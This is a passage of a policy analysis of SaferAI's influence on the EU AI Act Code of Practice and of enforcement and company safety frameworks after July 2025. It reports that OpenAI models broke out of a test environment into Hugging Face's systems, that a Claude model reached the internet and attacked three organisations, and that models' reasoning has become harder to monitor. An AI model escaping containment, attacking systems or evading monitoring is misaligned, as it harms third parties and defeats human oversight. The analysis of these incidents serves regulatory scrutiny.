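This estimate would be too high in the case of internal auditors if several participants got the idea from SaferAI. SaferAI had built a coalition of civil society groups before the drafting began, and without it those groups might not have made some of their suggestions. But the coalition campaigned for an open process, and there is no public evidence that its members coordinated their comments on risk management.

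SaferAI would have been hardest to replace as an advocate for its most specialised ideas, such as a numerical limit on risk, and these appear least in the final text. The chairs took up other proposals more fully, such as risk modelling and board oversight, but these had the most possible sources besides SaferAI.

Even the drafters had little control over some outcomes. They included the whistleblower commitment in earlier drafts, but it was later dropped. In their July 2025 statement, they still described whistleblower protection as a legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights as for people who report to national authorities. If the nine people writing the chapter could not secure the protection they thought necessary, one participant's support was unlikely to determine whether a measure was adopted.

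The final chapter would therefore probably have been much the same without SaferAI. SaferAI's most plausible contributions are details of the governance rules, particularly those added in the second draft, and support for measures that companies wanted to weaken.

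## What has happened under the Code since July 2025

Most of the leading Western developers have signed at least the Safety and Security chapter, but Meta has not. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also absent from the European Commission's list of signatories, as is SaferAI's client G42. Most of the 21 full signatories have little to do under the Safety and Security chapter, because it applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

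### A year without enforcement

The Act's duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission would rely on alerts from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, until enforcement began. The panel had only recently held its first meeting by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it can't have done much for most of that year.

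Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models for its own evaluations and require a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Signing the Code gives a company no immunity. According to the chapter's opening objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

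The AI Office also opened a secure channel through which people working with AI companies can report possible violations. The drafters had asked for one after the whistleblower clause was dropped from the Code. They had also endorsed a safety unit of 100 people, but a few months before the powers took effect, 40 people were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

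### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, more than ten months after the Code came out. It is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the company sends to the AI Office, and it also serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks, though not equally well.

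| SaferAI's proposal | What OpenAI's document contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk models | A statement that OpenAI conducts "systemic risk modelling" | Any scenario that runs from an attacker or a failure to the harm |
| Probability and severity | A statement that OpenAI estimates both for three of the four risks | The estimates, and any estimate for manipulation |
| Tiers set in advance | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical to nuclear risks, and for loss of control | Tiers for manipulation, and the test scores that mark each tier |
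| Named risk owners | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk | Anyone responsible for managing a particular risk |

The tiers are fairly concrete. At the second tier for cyberattacks, a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It says it has been cautious, for example by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

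The document does not assign particular safeguards to each tier, a part of SaferAI's method that the Code had already weakened. OpenAI only promises to match its safeguards to a model's capabilities, so a reader can't tell what protection a third-tier model would need. GovAI made the same point about biological risks in October 2026, recommending that companies "map capability thresholds to named responses".

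The gap on manipulation is more serious because the Code requires estimates for every identified risk. OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, since an influence campaign depends on how many people use a model and for what. But a company can estimate a risk without a decisive test, and the Code accepts estimates in words.

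OpenAI is also vague about outside evaluation, saying it "may solicit" independent experts, whereas the Code makes outside evaluation before release the default. Companies can be fined under SB 53 for breaking a published framework, which gives OpenAI a reason to write "may", so the wording doesn't show that it uses outside evaluators less than the Code requires.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and uses it for that law "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement describes a tiered system for judging models' capabilities in cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The list does not include manipulation, and the announcement does not mention probability estimates or anyone responsible for a particular risk, though Campos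 has pointed to the head of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as someone who could fill the Code's monitoring role.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them, which is close to what SaferAI wanted. But Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from this version, which moved the policy away from SaferAI's position on when to stop.

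In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a change it describes as "a minor revision." The Code's minimum security goal covers insiders, so Anthropic can't meet it with that standard alone.

xAI is the clearest case of a signatory whose public promises became weaker. Its final framework is dated 20 August 2025, by which time it had already signed the safety chapter. In that framework, xAI dropped an earlier promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. It did set a severity limit for misuse, without a probability, and Campos gave it credit for including risk owners.

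### Conduct or paperwork?

OpenAI now states that it models systemic risks and estimates their probability, but it still doesn't publish the estimates. Campos suspected that some companies were already making such estimates privately, so OpenAI may have started this work because of the Code, or may only have started mentioning it.

Anthropic and OpenAI present their current practices as a continuation of earlier ones. Anthropic wrote that much of its new framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes how the company follows the Code, and most of the practices it lists, such as system cards and outside testing, are older than the Code. Companies have an interest in presenting new duties as existing practice, but the policies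 they published before July 2025 support part of the claim.

California's law makes it even harder to attribute changes in companies' policies to the Code. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared those policies with the Code in November 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had not updated theirs since the Code was published. Both companies then published new frameworks intended for both California's law and the EU AI Act. Some details suggest the Code's influence, such as OpenAI's six-monthly check on whether a Model Report needs updating, which has exceptions copied from the Code. The main features, including tiers and a description of safeguards, would serve either law.

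There is some evidence that the Code has influenced companies internally. Campos said that company representatives he had spoken to gave the Code far higher priority than voluntary promises such as those made in Seoul. He said this in August 2025, before the companies had to show the AI Office very much.

### Campos's forecast

In the same talk, Campos said that 75% of the Code's commitments "would have to be fulfilled by mid-2026", but he called this a rough guess and added that the AI Office would decide. His guess is hard to test because he didn't specify what counts as fulfilling a commitment.

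The forecast is irrelevant as a statement about the law. Companies with new models had to comply with the Act from August 2025, but the AI Office could not force anyone to comply until August 2026, just after the period Campos had in mind.

Its accuracy as a forecast of conduct depends on how generously one counts. OpenAI's public framework contains something on each of the safety chapter's ten commitments, which gives 100%. But it has visible gaps on risk analysis and risk acceptance, both concerning manipulation, and on the allocation of responsibility. Excluding those three commitments gives 70%. Neither figure measures compliance, since OpenAI may have told the AI Office more than it told the public, and a paragraph about security doesn't prove that the security works.

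Public evidence can settle some of Campos's smaller predictions. He expected written risk scenarios to become more systematic, but OpenAI's summary doesn't contain any. He doubted that public summaries would include risk estimates, and OpenAI's doesn't. He also doubted that companies would have protection against insiders ready by mid-2026, but only an outside inspection could show whether he was right. He suggested that the AI Office might fine Meta within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends in February 2027. No fine on any company is public so far.

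### The AI Office's first actions

The AI Office used its powers for the first time in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name them. She said the Commission had asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

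These questions closely match parts of the Code that SaferAI had wanted, although they were also obvious questions to ask after that summer's incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, so the reporting duty appears to have worked at least once.

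The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission. Euronews, cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient.

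In November the Commission asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

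The biggest legal obstacle is that the attacks happened during testing. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers tests inside a company. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Papadatos had criticised this gap in the Code, and the cases could show how wide it is. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get round the people or systems overseeing it.

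### Objections to pace and definitions

Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the AI Office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, they urged EU leaders to take every available step, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for staff and tools to check claims about computing power and test results.

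The complaint about pace is only partly fair. The AI Office sent its first requests within about four weeks of getting its powers, and it has to establish the facts before it can impose a fine that would withstand a court challenge. But formal proceedings in December would come about five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and in that time a developer can replace the model that caused it.

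The reliance on companies' definitions is harder to defend. Martino Lena takes an example from OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a task in tests of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule and 50% under the other. If both companies start a risk tier at 60%, the model is in that tier at OpenAI but below it at the other company.

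Her second example is the release of Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating its underlying alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) as the main safeguard. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes models that can reliably evade such monitoring. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It wrote the second tier itself and decides whether a model has reached it. The AI Office can question that decision but has no tier of its own to check it against.

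GovAI also found that companies testing for biological risk have concentrated on the ordinary public version of a model. They have paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which may give selected users a model with different risks. Two companies could follow the same procedure and still give the AI Office different impressions of the danger.

### A second way in for outside research

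The Code's "state of the art" wording is one remedy, because it lets the standard rise without anyone redrafting the Code. A company whose method is cruder than the best published one may have to change it, within eight to twelve months by Campos's estimate. Before the Code, he said, researchers had to persuade developers to adopt a method voluntarily, which rarely worked if the method cost anything.

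SaferAI tried this approach in December 2025 with three connected papers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) examines risk modelling in five safety-critical fields, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns the lessons into a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The work addresses how to get from a test score to an amount of harm, a step that SaferAI's framework had left open.

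For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues first estimate the yearly damage with little or no use of AI, from threat reports, past cases and expert review. They break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Experts then estimate how the picture would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. The calculation has four factors:

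expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The following figures for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, are invented to show how the factors combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
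| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $39.6 million |

No factor rises by more than a quarter, but the expected damage almost doubles. A company that tested only whether the AI model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase. In the actual results, too, no single factor was key across the nine risk models. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.

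In practice the experts give ranges rather than single numbers. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damage, which can be wide. If the experts in the illustration agreed on everything except the number of groups, which they put between 50 and 150, the expected damage would be between $33 million and $99 million a year.

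Murray and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among the nine cybersecurity experts they consulted. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The method's estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones a regulator would most want to assess.

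The nine experts also worked on only one of the nine attacks. To cover more attacks, Murray and colleagues had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often lower, which lowered the estimated total risk. Their estimates also expressed less uncertainty. A company that used language models to save money might therefore get a precise figure that was too low.

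Benchmark scores also stop distinguishing a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one once models can solve every task in the set. Attackers adapt to new defences, so a risk model built on past attacks goes out of date, as SaferAI acknowledges in its review of other industries.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions "at this time". They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree and improve the estimates. The work is therefore plausibly state of the art for describing how an attack leads to harm, but not yet for deciding whether to release a model. A year after the papers came out, there is no public sign that the AI Office has asked a company to use the method, so Campos's estimate of eight to twelve months looks optimistic for SaferAI's own research.

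### SaferAI as a contractor

SaferAI can influence how the AI Office judges risk more directly through its contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026), another member of the consortium, confirms SaferAI's membership. The members will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. They will then build tests based on these, try to get models to provide dangerous help, and shape a standard format for reporting the results. Common thresholds and formats would address some of the complaints about companies' own definitions, at least for these risks.

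The contract began after the Code was finished, but bidding opened while the chairs were still writing the final text. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission had opened the €9 million tender, of which this contract is one of six parts, by 2 May 2025. SaferAI may therefore have known during the last ten weeks of drafting that the AI Office was a possible client. Nothing public suggests that this changed what SaferAI asked for.

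The contract limits how far outsiders can treat SaferAI as an independent judge of the AI Office. SaferAI would risk a source of income by calling enforcement weak, and it benefits if the AI Office decides that companies need more quantitative risk modelling. SaferAI also rates AI companies, and the AI Office may assess those companies' models using thresholds that SaferAI helped to write. A company that received both a low rating and an unfavourable assessment could reasonably question whether the two judgements were independent.

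Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. Adam Gleave, who donated to SaferAI, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the group. He also sits on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, as do the drafters Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. A contract also doesn't necessarily stop an organisation from criticising the rules. GovAI is a subcontractor on the same project, and eight months after the announcement it published a criticism of how much discretion the rules on biological risk leave to companies.
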